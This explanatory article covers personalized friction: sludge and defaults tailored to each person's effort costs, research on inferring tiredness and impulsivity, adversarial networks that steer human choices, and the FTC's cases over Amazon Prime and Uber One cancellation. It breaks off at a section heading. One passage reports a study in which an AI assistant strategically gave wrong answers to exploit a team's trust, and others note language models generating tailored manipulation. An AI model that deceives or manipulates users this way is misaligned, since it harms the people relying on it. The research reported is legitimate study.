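# Personalized friction: obstacles and defaults tailored to each person's effort costs and weak moments

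## What personalized friction is, and where the idea came from

Personalized friction is the practice of giving each person the amount of hassle, or the default option, most likely to make that person give up or go along. Suppose that Ruth and Dan have identical $10-a-month contracts with a streaming service, and both press "cancel." Ruth only has to confirm on one page. Dan gets a list of what he will lose, a questionnaire, a discount offer, a demand that he log in again, and two more pages after that. The company has estimated from their past behavior that Dan will probably give up partway and Ruth will not. Showing Ruth the extra pages would earn the company nothing and might lead her to complain.

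### Friction, sludge and defaults

Friction is the time, steps or thought needed to get something done, whatever purpose the friction serves. Some friction helps, as when a bank makes a customer confirm a large transfer. *Good and bad frictions in customer experience* (2024) warns that people who meet too little friction may think less about their decisions.

Sludge is friction that works against the person who faces it and serves the party that imposes it. The word comes from the economist Richard Thaler, who with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had made "nudges" famous: changes in how choices are laid out that steer people while leaving every option open. In *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), Thaler wanted a name for the misuse of the same techniques, and he told Quartz that sludge has two marks, "Friction and bad intentions." The second mark is hard to apply when software picks the obstacle,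 because a program that has learned which screen keeps customers has no intentions, so it is safer to ask whom the friction serves.

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. According to *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), the British designer Harry Brignull popularized the term, along with "roach motel" for a service that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Sludge and dark patterns only partly overlap. A countdown timer at a checkout is a dark pattern that hurries people along, while a forty-minute phone queue is sludge with no screen involved. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition, quoted in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), refers to designers who "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them, but the same paper points out that manipulative output from a language model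 can emerge from training without anyone having planned it.

The default is what happens if the person does nothing. For a subscriber, that is usually another charge. Lawyers call this arrangement a negative option, meaning a contract in which the customer's silence counts as consent to pay again. So when Dan closes his laptop on the fourth page, he gets the outcome the company chose.

### A simple model of giving up

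Effort cost is how much a unit of hassle, such as one more screen or minute, costs a given person, measured against what that person stands to gain. Write *b* for the benefit of finishing a task, *n* for the number of steps, and *c* for what each step costs this person. The person finishes if

*b* > *n* · *c*

Suppose cancelling tonight instead of in three months saves $30. Ruth reads fast and would pay about $2 to skip a screen. Avoiding the six screens Dan sees would be worth about $12 to her, so she would cancel even if she had to go through them. Dan has just finished a late shift and would pay $6 to skip each screen. Avoiding all six is worth $36 to him, so he stays subscribed. If the company had shown each of them only one screen, both would have cancelled.

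The breaking point is *b*/*c*, which is five screens for Dan and fifteen for Ruth. Since only the ratio matters, the company doesn't need to know whether Dan is exhausted or just doesn't care much about $30. The value of *c* also changes over time. On a Saturday morning, a screen might cost Dan $3, and he would get through all six.

In deceptive.design's *Resource depletion and pressure*, Brignull describes a trial in which the Behavioural Insights Team and HMRC, the British tax authority, wrote to thousands of people about their tax bills. One version of the letter gave the address of the payment form, and the other gave the address of a page with a link to the form. The extra click cut the share of people who completed the task by 5.1 percentage points. In the model, going from *n* steps to *n* + 1 loses only the people whose *c* lies between *b*/(*n* + 1) and *b*/*n*. If we assume that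 an extra click never makes anyone more likely to pay, it left the outcome unchanged for about 95 recipients in 100.

The inequality assumes that people know *n* when they start, but in a cancellation maze they don't. Dan may start because he expects two screens, then quit on the fourth with $24 of effort gone and the subscription still running, which leaves him worse off than if he had never tried. The inequality also leaves out that the effort cost per step tends to rise for people, though not for software, because people tire and start taking mental shortcuts, as Brignull notes.

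A person's *c* can also vary with the kind of hassle. In a survey of 1,591 people in Ireland, *Vulnerability to and acceptability of different types of sludge* (2025) found that respondents felt particularly vulnerable to outdated websites with broken links, unfriendly staff, documents full of jargon and sites that are hard to navigate. These findings are averages of self-reported answers. Still, someone who easily clicks through six screens may put off one phone call for months, so a company that wants to stop a particular person has to choose the type of obstacle as well as the number.

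People at one end of the range have the most to lose. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) presents a theoretical model of subscriptions that represents attention much as *c* represents effort. In the model, helping a very disorganized customer become moderately organized does far more good than helping an organized one improve further.

### From market manipulation to digital market manipulation

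The idea that sellers would look for such weaknesses came out of an argument in American law and economics. By the late 1990s, psychologists had spent decades cataloguing how people depart from rational choice, and legal scholars had begun adding those biases to their models as fixed facts about consumers. Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, objected that the biases would not stay fixed, because their strength depends on the setting, much of which sellers control. If a regulator can word a hazard warning so that people take the danger seriously, a manufacturer can use advertising, promotion and price to make the same product seem safe.

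Hanson and Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for one party swaying the outcome by controlling the format of information, the presentation of choices and the setting of the transaction. Competition pushes firms toward it, since a firm that declines to exploit a bias can lose out to rivals that do. Hanson and Kysar expected manufacturers to use consumers' irrational tendencies "whether consciously or not", a description that fits a learning program better than Thaler's "bad intentions" does. In a companion article the same year, they gathered evidence from supermarkets, gas stations and especially the cigarette industry.

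Nearly all of this manipulation was the same for everyone. A price of $9.99, for example, looks the same to every shopper, including those it doesn't fool. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo asked what changes when people shop online. He described the older theory as "nudging for profit" and suspected that it had so little effect on policy because the stakes in each sale were small, such as a slightly higher price or an impulse purchase. Digital commerce could raise those stakes because buyers and sellers deal with each other through technology.

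A firm can study each consumer through its website, which can log how often she has visited, what she almost bought and where she was at the time. It can then search these records for biases, without starting from a hunch as a psychologist would. Calo first describes a method in which the firm models the rational choice and searches millions of transactions for departures from it. He concedes that this would probably fail, because what is rational for a young investor may not be for an old one. In the workable version, the firm looks for departures from typical behavior, or from a model of the individual customer, and picks out those that made it money. It then waits for the same circumstances to recur. If people pay more for silver jewelry after a power cut, the firm can profit without knowing why.

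People also differ enough to make personalization worthwhile. Calo cites experiments in which a casual-looking website made subjects more willing to admit to things like cheating or drug use, but notes that it had no effect on some of them.

Firms also design the whole interface, including its defaults. Calo gives the example of Facebook, where users had been disclosing less and less about themselves until the company changed some of its privacy defaults around 2009. Disclosure then rose again.

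Phones also let firms make offers at any hour, not only when someone has decided to go shopping. Calo imagines a firm that counts the decisions a customer makes on her phone and targets her when she is most depleted. Psychologists have since had trouble reproducing the willpower research behind that example, but the firm could instead use a log of the hours at which people tend to give in.

Salespeople have always sized up individual customers, and junk mail has always been systematic, but nobody had done both at scale. Calo calls the combination "the systemization of the personal". A site that adapts to a visitor's language or eyesight also does both, and no one should object to that. Calo therefore draws the line where the company's interests diverge from the customer's. This test avoids having to settle what philosophers mean by autonomy, and it leaves open how far American free-speech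 law would let regulators act. Cancellation is one of the clearest commercial examples of divergent interests.

Calo admitted that he was partly speculating about how much of this was happening in 2014. The early signs were a patent application from the mailing company Pitney Bowes for advertising built on behavioral economics, a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable consumers, and a handful of academic experiments. Most of these examples were about getting people to buy. Personalized friction applies the theory to leaving, claiming and refusing, where the firm wants the customer to do nothing and much of the effect comes from the default.

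Later writers extended the theory. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) envision a shift from uniform or coarsely set prices and products to individual ones, which they think will often be good for people. In *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), Bar-Gill and Sunstein see a danger for consumers who lack information or have biases that an algorithm can exploit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) contrasts the pre-checked box, which is the same for every visitor, with a language model that can generate manipulation in real time for the person it is talking to.

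### Four grades of tailoring

"Coarsely set" can describe many levels of personalization between giving everybody the same maze and designing one for Dan. Four grades of personalization are enough to sort most cases.

| Grade | What the firm uses | At the cancel button |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing about the person | Everyone gets six screens |
| Set by group | A category, such as country or price plan | Customers in one country get six screens, those in another get one |
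| State-triggered | The present state of the account or person | Anyone within two days of renewal gets six screens |
| Individually learned | An estimate of this person's effort cost, tiredness or impulsivity | Dan gets six screens, Ruth gets one |

Only individually learned friction is personalized in the strict sense. Uniform friction gives everyone the same obstacle, but its effect can differ, as when six screens stop Dan but not Ruth. State-triggered friction is harder to distinguish from individually learned friction. A rule that adds screens after 11 p.m. catches many tired people, but it applies to anyone awake at that hour and doesn't use a model of Dan. A workable test is whether two customers in the same group and the same state get different routes. If they do, and the company isn't assigning routes at random as an experiment, it is using something it has learned about them as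 individuals.

In *Personalized nudging*, which discusses nudges meant to help people, Mills (2022) distinguishes personalizing the choice someone is steered toward from personalizing the method of steering. A company might steer Ruth toward a cheaper plan and Dan toward keeping his current one, or steer both toward keeping their current plans and vary only how much hassle each faces. Mills adds that the data for this need not be "big data". Smaller platforms may therefore be able to do it too.

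### Infer, choose, measure

In its full form, the practice is a loop in which the firm infers how much hassle a person will tolerate, chooses an obstacle to match, measures the result, and updates its estimate.

Dan once abandoned a refund form on its third page, he never opens billing emails, and it is nearly midnight. From this the software estimates that five or more screens will stop him from cancelling, so it shows him six, and he stays. That alone is weak evidence that the extra screens worked, because he might have given up after one. The company therefore gives the short route to some customers who resemble Dan and compares how many in each group are still paying a month later. The software uses the difference to update its estimate for the next customer like him. A running record of which customers stayed after which screens can be enough for this, so the software doesn't need to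 label anyone "tired".

Calo had found a precedent for each step. In persuasion profiling, researchers learned which kind of appeal works on a given person, so that one shopper reads that a toothpaste is a best seller and another reads that supplies are limited. In website "morphing", researchers changed a page's layout to suit a visitor's style of thinking, such as impulsive or deliberative, and judged the result by the likelihood of a sale. The precedent for measurement is A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. None of these precedents was about keeping people from leaving, and most documented cases since then show only one or two of the steps.

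### Why a firm would tailor at all

Companies can make money from obstacles. *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023) cites a 2022 survey of 2,500 Americans in which a third were paying for subscriptions they did not use and 42% felt "locked in" to their plans. A company could show everyone the same six screens, and many do something similar.

But obstacles also hurt the company. Angry customers complain, some of them in public. A Reddit forum that collects hostile designs has 3 million members, and several of its threads are about cancelling subscriptions. Obstacles have become a legal risk too. Germany, for one, now requires a termination button. Econlife (2025), an economics blog, lists sludge as one reason for the anger that consumers reported in a 2023 survey of customer rage, but doesn't estimate how much that anger costs companies. According to Calo, a retailer also loses some customers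 whenever it changes its site for everyone at once, because the new version doesn't suit them.

An example with invented figures shows why tailoring can earn a firm more. Suppose 100 people press "cancel" and six screens of obstacles would make 20 of them stay. Each customer kept is worth $30, and each person who sees the screens costs the firm an average of *k* dollars in complaints, bad press and legal risk. Showing the screens to everyone earns 600 − 100*k* dollars, while showing them only to the 20 who would stay earns 600 − 20*k*. If *k* is 7, the firm loses $100 with the first approach and makes $460 with the second. Tailoring can be profitable even when the predictions are fairly poor. If a model picks 40 people and only 15 of them are among the 20, the firm still makes $170.

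If *k* were zero, both versions would earn $600 and no company would pay for predictions. The incentive to tailor therefore grows as complaints and fines get more expensive, until showing Dan the screens costs the company more than it gains from him. Ruth is probably also more likely than Dan to write to a regulator, which gives the company another reason to let her leave quickly.

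## Experiments that infer a person's weak points and steer by them

A company has to be able to tell Dan and Ruth apart before it can give him six screens and her one. Most of the evidence on how much behavior reveals about a person comes from research with other aims, such as treating depression or keeping tired doctors from making mistakes. A pattern can be very reliable across thousands of people and still reveal little about any one of them. How long a finding stays true also matters, since Dan's dislike of paperwork may last for decades, while his exhaustion after a late shift is gone by Saturday.

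### Effort cost

Psychologists measure effort cost by offering people rewards for tedious work and seeing which offers they turn down. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making*, Mehrhof and Nord (2025) built an online game in which players click a mouse to make an octopus chase a shrimp. Each of 994 people in Britain first clicked as fast as they could, so that the game could set four effort levels relative to each person's maximum. The easiest level was 30% of top speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest was 90% for 17 seconds.

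The players then got 64 offers, each a choice between doing the clicking for two to five points and waiting just as long for one point. After a player accepted an offer, the next one was harder or worth fewer points. After a refusal, it was easier or worth more. The offers gradually converged on the point where that player would start refusing.

Mehrhof and Nord fitted a formula to each player's choices. If *R* is the reward and *E* the effort, the value of an offer is

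value = *β*<sub>R</sub> · *R* − *β*<sub>E</sub> · *E*²

and the chance of accepting it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*α* + value)</sup>)

Here *β*<sub>E</sub> measures how strongly effort deters this person, and is the closest thing to *c* in the simple model of giving up. *β*<sub>R</sub> measures how strongly the reward attracts them, and *α* is their general readiness to say yes. The model fitted the data better with effort squared than unsquared, so going from hard to very hard deters people more than going from easy to moderate.

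The average player accepted 77% of offers, but individuals ranged from 16% to 100%. To find out whether these differences last, Mehrhof and Nord tested 30 people in person twice, about a week apart and at the same time of day. The numbers fitted to a person's choices in either session predicted their choices in the other better than the group's average numbers did. This matters to a company because tailoring only makes sense if a customer's own data predict their behavior better than the average customer's data do. However, the sample was small and a week is a short time.

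The study also has some evidence on temporary states. Among 197 people who were clearly morning types or evening types, evening types who played in the morning were less willing to take on effort than evening types who played in the evening. The difference appeared in *α*, with no sign of one in *β*<sub>E</sub>. So the wrong time of day may make people less willing to start a task without making each extra bit of effort more off-putting. Each person played at only one time of day, however, so the study doesn't show any individual changing over the day.

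*α* was also lower in people with more apathy or less capacity for pleasure, and lower in 56 people with current depression than in 56 similar people without it. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* had people squeeze a device instead of using a mouse, and also found that currently and formerly depressed people were less willing to exert effort. Software that sorted customers by their tolerance for hassle might therefore single out depressed people more often than others, even if it wasn't designed to identify them.

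A company can't ask its subscribers to play an octopus game for half an hour, so it would have to estimate the same quantities from behavior such as abandoning a form. Clicking fast is also a different kind of effort from reading a fourth page of retention offers.

### Tiredness

A search engine can time its users' typing without installing anything. Each time someone presses a key in the search box, the page requests suggested completions, so the time between two requests shows how long one keystroke took. Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues (2017), in *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing*, studied 31,793 Americans who agreed to link their searches on Microsoft's Bing to sleep data from their Microsoft wristbands. The data covered 75 million timed keystrokes and clicks and 3 million nights of sleep over 18 months.

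People performed worst during the hours when they were usually asleep, by up to 31%. Those who went to bed early were slowest at about 4 a.m., and the latest sleepers at about 7 a.m. After two nights in a row with less than six hours of sleep, people were slower for the next six days. Althoff and colleagues checked that the daily rhythm appeared within each person's own record, since it could otherwise have come from different people searching at different hours. Only 6% of the users were women, and the study left out phones.

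The effect looks much smaller on phones. In *Patterns of smartphone typing performance by time awake*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed 366 first-year trainee doctors in the United States for two months, using iPhone software that recorded their typing speed but not what they typed. Speed peaked about 7.5 hours after waking, at roughly 0.1 standard deviations above each doctor's own average, and had fallen to 0.1 below that average after about 15 hours awake. Even in the best hours, more than 40% of sessions were slower than this later level, perhaps because the doctor was choosing her words or walking.

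A rough calculation shows that one session reveals little. The peak and the late-evening low are about 0.2 standard deviations apart. If speeds follow a bell curve and we compare one session of each kind from the same doctor, the late-evening session will be slower about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing averages over 100 independent sessions of each kind raises the figure to 92%. But those averages show her usual daily rhythm, which is a fairly stable trait, and we still don't know whether she slept badly last night. Fang and colleagues also found that the doctors' peaks and troughs came at different times, and that neither age nor sex explained the differences.

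A richer signal may do better. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard* describes a classifier that relies mainly on how long people hold down each key. It distinguished typing done just after waking, when people were groggy, from their normal typing with a score of 0.93, and 0.91 when they repeated the test more than a week later. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random groggy sample as groggier than a random rested one, and the comparable score for the trainee doctors is the 0.56 above. But the classifier's results come from only 14 people, and grogginess on waking may be easier to detect than fatigue that builds up over a long day.

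A signal can look strong in a large dataset and still be weak for individuals. Althoff, Horvitz and White (2018), in *Psychomotor function measured via online activity predicts motor vehicle fatality risk*, averaged 16 billion keystrokes by county and found that American counties with slower typing had more road deaths. The rank correlation across 2,723 counties was 0.61, and the link remained after adjustments for factors such as age, income and long commutes. The result is strong for counties, but the researchers left it to future work to test whether a slow typist is more likely to crash.

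None of these typing studies tested whether people give up sooner when they type slowly. A company would have to test that itself.

### Impulsivity

Researchers often measure impulsivity by delay discounting, which is how quickly a reward loses value for someone as it moves into the future. The usual formula is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay in days, *V* is what the reward is worth to the person now, and *k* is that person's discount rate. Someone who would rather have €15 today than €35 in 13 days has a *k* of more than about 0.10.

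Discounting matters for cancellation because the hassle comes now and the savings come later, so impulsivity lowers *b* rather than raising *c*. A saving of $30 that arrives in 30 days is worth about $23 today to someone with a *k* of 0.01, but only $7.50 to someone with a *k* of 0.1. If each of them finds a screen as unpleasant as losing $2, the patient person will put up with 11 screens and the impatient one with three.

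Schulz van Endert and Mohr (2020), in *Likes and impulsivity*, tested whether phone use reveals how impatient a person is. They invited iPhone owners to a session in Berlin without telling them beforehand what it was about, and had them make 27 choices between smaller immediate and larger delayed sums. Then, with the owners' consent, they photographed the phones' battery screens, which list the time spent in each app over the previous week or so. Among the 101 people with usable data, whose average age was about 22, those with more screen time made fewer patient choices (r = −0.25). Time spent on social media and games, in particular, predicted impatience.

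A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. If both measures followed a bell curve, we could use it to guess whether someone is more or less impulsive than the median and be right about 58% of the time.

Discount rates are fairly stable, so this is evidence about a trait. Impulse control also varies from moment to moment, and two research teams have tried to track it with phones. In *mPulse Mobile Sensing Model for Passive Detection of Impulsive Behavior*, Wen, Sobolev and colleagues (2021) explored whether phone sensors can detect when people feel and act impulsively. In *Using Smartphone Sensor Data to Assess Inhibitory Control in the Wild*, Tseng, Costa and colleagues (2020) built an app that pairs records of phone use with short tests of how well someone can stop an action already under way. They hoped such systems would help people manage their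 self-control, but a company could use the same readings to choose when to send an offer.

A guess that is right 58% of the time would be enough to make a profit in the earlier example, where 100 people press "cancel" and six screens would stop 20 of them from canceling. With the same costs, showing the screens to 40 people chosen at random would reach 8 of the 20 on average and lose the firm $40. None of these studies tested whether screen time predicts giving up, but if it did so as well as it predicted impatience in Berlin, the 40 heaviest phone users would include 10.8 of the 20 on average, and the firm would make $44.

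### Training a machine to steer people

A company doesn't need to measure named traits to steer people by their weak points. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained software to push people toward particular choices without telling the software what those people's weaknesses were.

They began by training a neural network to imitate people. After every choice, the network takes in the choice and its outcome, updates a small set of numbers that summarizes the history so far, and outputs the probability of each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit what real people did. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already tried this on 101 people, about two thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder. Within each diagnostic group, they trained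 the network on everyone but one person and tested it on that person's choices, which it predicted better than any of four more conventional models. It also reproduced an odd habit of the healthy participants, who were less likely to press a button again right after it had earned a reward. The simplest models of learning from reward can't produce that pattern.

Next, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained a second network, the adversary, against the imitation. The adversary controls parts of the task, such as which choices pay off, and earns points whenever the imitation does what the researchers want. It learns by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than human volunteers could complete.

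Finally, they tested the adversary on real people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In two of the three tasks, the imitation network kept a running summary of each participant's choices, which the adversary used to decide its next move.

| Task | People used to train the imitation | People tested | Adapted to each participant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
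| Choose between two squares | 484 | 157 | Yes | 70% picked the target square on average, against 50% for an even split |
| Hold back a key press | 770 | 139 | No | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest with a partner | 232 | 209 against a profit-seeking adversary, 155 against a fairness-seeking one | Yes | The first earned more than random repayments did, and the second left a smaller gap between the players |

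In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and earned a cent for each smiley face they found. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't just pay people for choosing the target. In simulations, it got around this by placing the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square, which used them up unseen. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing, and go straight back to the target. For them, the adversary placed a reward behind the other square just after they had left it.

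This depended on having a good model of people. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but it got the model that imitated humans to do so only 58% of the time.

The second task had participants press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how anyone was doing. It put more of them toward the end of the 350 trials, when people made more mistakes. Participants made about 23% more errors than with a random order, and the extra errors therefore came from a weakness they shared. In the terms used for cancellation screens, this was a uniform obstacle placed where most people are getting tired.

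The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round the participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary, playing the partner, decided how much to pay back. When set to maximize its profit, the adversary started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once the participant trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage them to invest more. When set to maximize fairness, it steered the participant in the same way to even out the two players' earnings. The method can therefore serve participants as well as exploit them, depending on the goal the researchers choose.

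The adversary used the same network for everyone, but in the first and third tasks it learned how to steer each person from their earlier choices, so it could treat two people at the same point in the game differently.

### What adapting to the person adds

The 70% figure doesn't show how much the adaptation mattered, because the first task had no fixed reward schedule for comparison. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) gives some idea. It describes a competition, built on nearly the same task, in which researchers submitted reward schedules for pushing people toward one of two options. Some schedules were fixed in advance and others responded to the participant's choices. The organizers tested them on 3,521 people, again with 25 rewards for each option.

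The winning entry, designed by Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, was one of those that responded to participants' choices. It rewarded the target option in an easy-to-follow pattern and stopped the pattern whenever the participant strayed. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time. Two versions of the entry beat a leading fixed schedule by about 5 percentage points, so the fixed schedule reached about 65%. By those numbers, the fixed schedule produced around three quarters of the shift away from an even split without reacting to anyone's choices. The comparison is imperfect because the schedules also differed in ways other than whether they adapted.

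Participants who were steered also found fewer rewards. Among people who faced the winning entry, those who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

The contest's organizers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), drew a different lesson in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. They concluded that designs based on quantitative models of choice worked best, whereas Shani-Narkiss and colleagues had built theirs around the psychological idea that people like regularity. The dispute is about which method works better, so it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about exploitation.

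Ordinary behavior may also reveal who is easiest to steer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted small networks with four internal units to people's choices in two of these tasks. Features of the network fitted to someone's normal play predicted how much an adversary would disrupt parts of that network, with a correlation of −0.60. This link is much stronger than the one between screen time and impatience, but it concerns changes in a fitted model, and the prediction used behavior from the same sort of task. George and colleagues propose using the link to detect manipulation early, though it could equally help a manipulator choose whom to target.

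Steering also works in a setting closer to everyday use of AI. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant and decided each round how much weight to give one another and the assistant. For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it used a model of how the team's trust would change to decide when to give a wrong answer. When it gave one, it repeated the answer of the teammate with the best record so far, if that teammate was also wrong. Two versions of this attack, one based on a psychological theory of trust and the other on a neural network, both hurt the teams' performance. But the students trusted the assistant less as they saw it fail, so it lost some of the influence the attack depended on.

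None of these studies tested a real cancellation obstacle tailored to a person's estimated effort cost. Participants in the steering experiments were playing for cents, and the adversary could observe many choices from each person within minutes. A subscriber may cancel a service only once, so a company would have to rely on other records of that person and on data from similar customers. A large subscription company already has the tools to test the full practice on its own customers, but it has little reason to publish the results.

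## Amazon Prime and Uber One: the same maze for all, and a maze that appears before renewal

Dan's six screens are invented, but two American lawsuits describe real cancellation routes of about that length. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in 2023 over its Prime membership and Uber in 2025 over Uber One, a subscription that gives discounts on rides and food deliveries. Both cases rest partly on a federal statute that requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. Amazon gave nearly the same obstacles to everyone who tried to cancel. According to the FTC, Uber had a long route and a much longer one, and which one a customer got depended on how close they were to renewal.

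### Amazon's "Iliad"

Amazon internally called the Prime cancellation process "Iliad". According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon launched it in 2016 and left it largely unchanged in the United States until about April 2023. Joining Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six. To cancel, customers first had to find the starting point, the eleventh link in the third column of a drop-down menu, and then go through four pages.

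| Page | What the customer saw | Choices that did not cancel | How to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Central | A menu under "Manage Membership" | Share benefits, get a reminder before renewal | "End Membership" |
| First Iliad page | A look back at the customer's "journey with Prime", with links to deals, videos and music | Get a reminder, keep benefits, follow any link | "Continue to Cancel" |
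| Second Iliad page | An offer to switch between monthly and annual payment, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about lost offers | Get a reminder, keep the membership, take an offer | "Continue to Cancel" |
| Third Iliad page | Five choices and more warnings | Get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it | "End on [date]" or, at the very bottom, "End Now" |

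The FTC counts only "End Now" as cancelling, because it took effect immediately and gave a partial refund. That is a little strict, since "End on [date]" gave no refund but stopped future charges, which is all that many people want.

On a phone, cancelling took at least eight taps across eight pages. People who had joined through Amazon's Fire TV could not cancel there and had to use a computer or phone. Customer service agents often sent callers back to the same cancellation process, Iliad. Details that the FTC first kept secret and later published included a company policy requiring this, even though the agents could have cancelled the membership themselves.

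Iliad was almost entirely uniform sludge. Its first page was personalized to list the services each customer had used, and phone users had to get through more pages than desktop users. But nothing in the complaint suggests that the number of steps depended on an estimate of how much hassle someone would put up with. Ruth and Dan would have faced the same steps if they had used the same device.

### What Amazon measured

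The FTC alleges that Amazon judged Iliad by the number of cancellations it prevented. That number includes both people who changed their minds and people who gave up. The complaint has two figures for 2020 that would help to separate them, but both are redacted in the public version. The first is the share of people who clicked "End Membership" and did not go on to cancel, and the second is the share of those people who then used no Prime services for 30 days. The second figure roughly measures how many gave up, because someone persuaded by the page of benefits would probably use at least one Prime service within a month.

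The best public estimate of Iliad's effect comes from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Prime cancellations fell by 14% at one point in 2017 after Iliad's launch, according to Inverse's *Are You Sure?*, which dates the launch to 2017 rather than 2016. Vice's *FTC sues Amazon over tricking users into signing up for Prime* repeats the 14% figure, along with Amazon's reply that the FTC's claims were false. A fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly chosen groups, because prices, programs and the mix of members may also have changed. The figure also doesn't distinguish members who were persuaded to stay from those who gave up because the process wore them out.

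Amazon tested changes to its sign-up pages on small groups of customers. In 2018, a team on a project called Lucent replaced the button "Get FREE two-day shipping", which enrolled people in Prime, with "Start your 30-day FREE trial", and made the price and automatic renewal easier to see. The clearer pages reduced subscriptions, and the Prime division ended the project. The FTC counts four such experiments between 2018 and 2021 and alleges that Amazon's leaders reversed the changes each time because subscriptions fell. Amazon assessed the Prime division largely on subscription numbers and a separate design group partly on how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated, so a change could count as a success for the design group even if it reduced subscriptions.

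Some Amazon employees also knew that people had trouble leaving Prime. According to an internal memo from November 2019, customers who tried to cancel "struggled with the process (how, where, and when)" (cited in a court ruling quoted by Morton, 2025, *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit*).

Iliad may have helped some members. The FTC itself alleges that Amazon designed it to tell people what they would lose and how else they could pay. A student who didn't know about the student discount might have saved enough on the second page to far outweigh the effort of reading it, but the same page was only an obstacle for someone who had never meant to join.

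Amazon mainly argued that the obstacle was small. Its lawyer told the jury that cancelling took about 40 seconds before the 2023 changes and 21 to 24 seconds on average afterwards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens*. He also accused the government of a "cherry-picked" reading of the company's documents. But cancellation time can only be measured for people who finish cancelling, so the average can fall because slower people give up. If Ruth needs 30 seconds and Dan needs 90, the average is 60 seconds when both finish and 30 seconds when Dan gives up on the third page.

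### The settlement

Days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. He left the question of whether Iliad was "simple" for the trial because the evidence conflicted, as Morton reports. The jury never decided that question because Amazon settled on September 25, 2025, just after the trial began, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

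Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. Amazon must now let customers cancel by the same method they used to join, and the process can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The company maintained that it and its executives had followed the law.

IBTimes UK's *Amazon $2.5B FTC Settlement* explains that the refunds cover people who joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages or who tried and failed to cancel online between June 2019 and June 2025, as long as they had made little use of Prime. Amazon decides who qualifies from its own records, so those records presumably show which customers started to cancel and didn't finish. A company would need that information to begin to estimate how much difficulty makes each customer give up, though the FTC does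 not allege that Amazon used it that way.

By September 9, 2026, Amazon had issued more than $845 million in payments, but customers had accepted only about $235.5 million, or 28%. The court figures don't show why, but some people may have taken the payment for a scam, and others may have put off accepting it. The FTC has since announced that millions more customers qualify. People who accepted an earlier refund may get up to $149 extra by the spring of 2027 if too much of the money is still unclaimed.

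### Uber's ordinary route

The case against Uber is still open, and what follows are allegations from the *Second Amended Complaint* (2026), which the FTC filed in May 2026 with 21 states and the District of Columbia. By September 2024, Uber had enrolled more than 28.7 million people in Uber One, usually at $9.99 a month or $96 a year, with a promise that they could "cancel anytime".

A customer who wanted to cancel started at the app's home screen, which didn't mention Uber One. She had to open the "Account" tab, scroll down to "Uber One", scroll again to "Manage membership", and scroll once more to find "End membership" on the fourth screen, the first to mention canceling. The fifth screen asked why she was leaving and wouldn't let her continue until she picked one of six reasons. The sixth offered to pause the membership for a month. The seventh offered a lower price for a limited time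 and was the first screen where she could press "End Uber One". The FTC counts at least 7 screens and 12 actions, including scrolling, for someone who never takes a wrong turn.

The button to continue cancelling also moved. It was above the button to keep Uber One on the survey screen, but below the button to pause the membership on the next screen. Someone who tapped the same spot twice would pause her membership instead of ending it, and Uber would start charging her again a month later.

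The screens after the survey depended on the answer. The complaint mentions this in a single sentence and doesn't specify which reasons led to which screens, or whether some answers led to more screens than others. Matching an offer to a customer's reason for leaving can be reasonable. A customer who finds the fees too high might want a discount, while one who is going abroad might prefer a pause. But two people who pressed "End membership" at the same moment could see different screens because of what the app had just learned about each of them. The customers supplied this information themselves, and it concerned their reasons for leaving, so it was far from an estimate of their effort costs.

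### The last 48 hours

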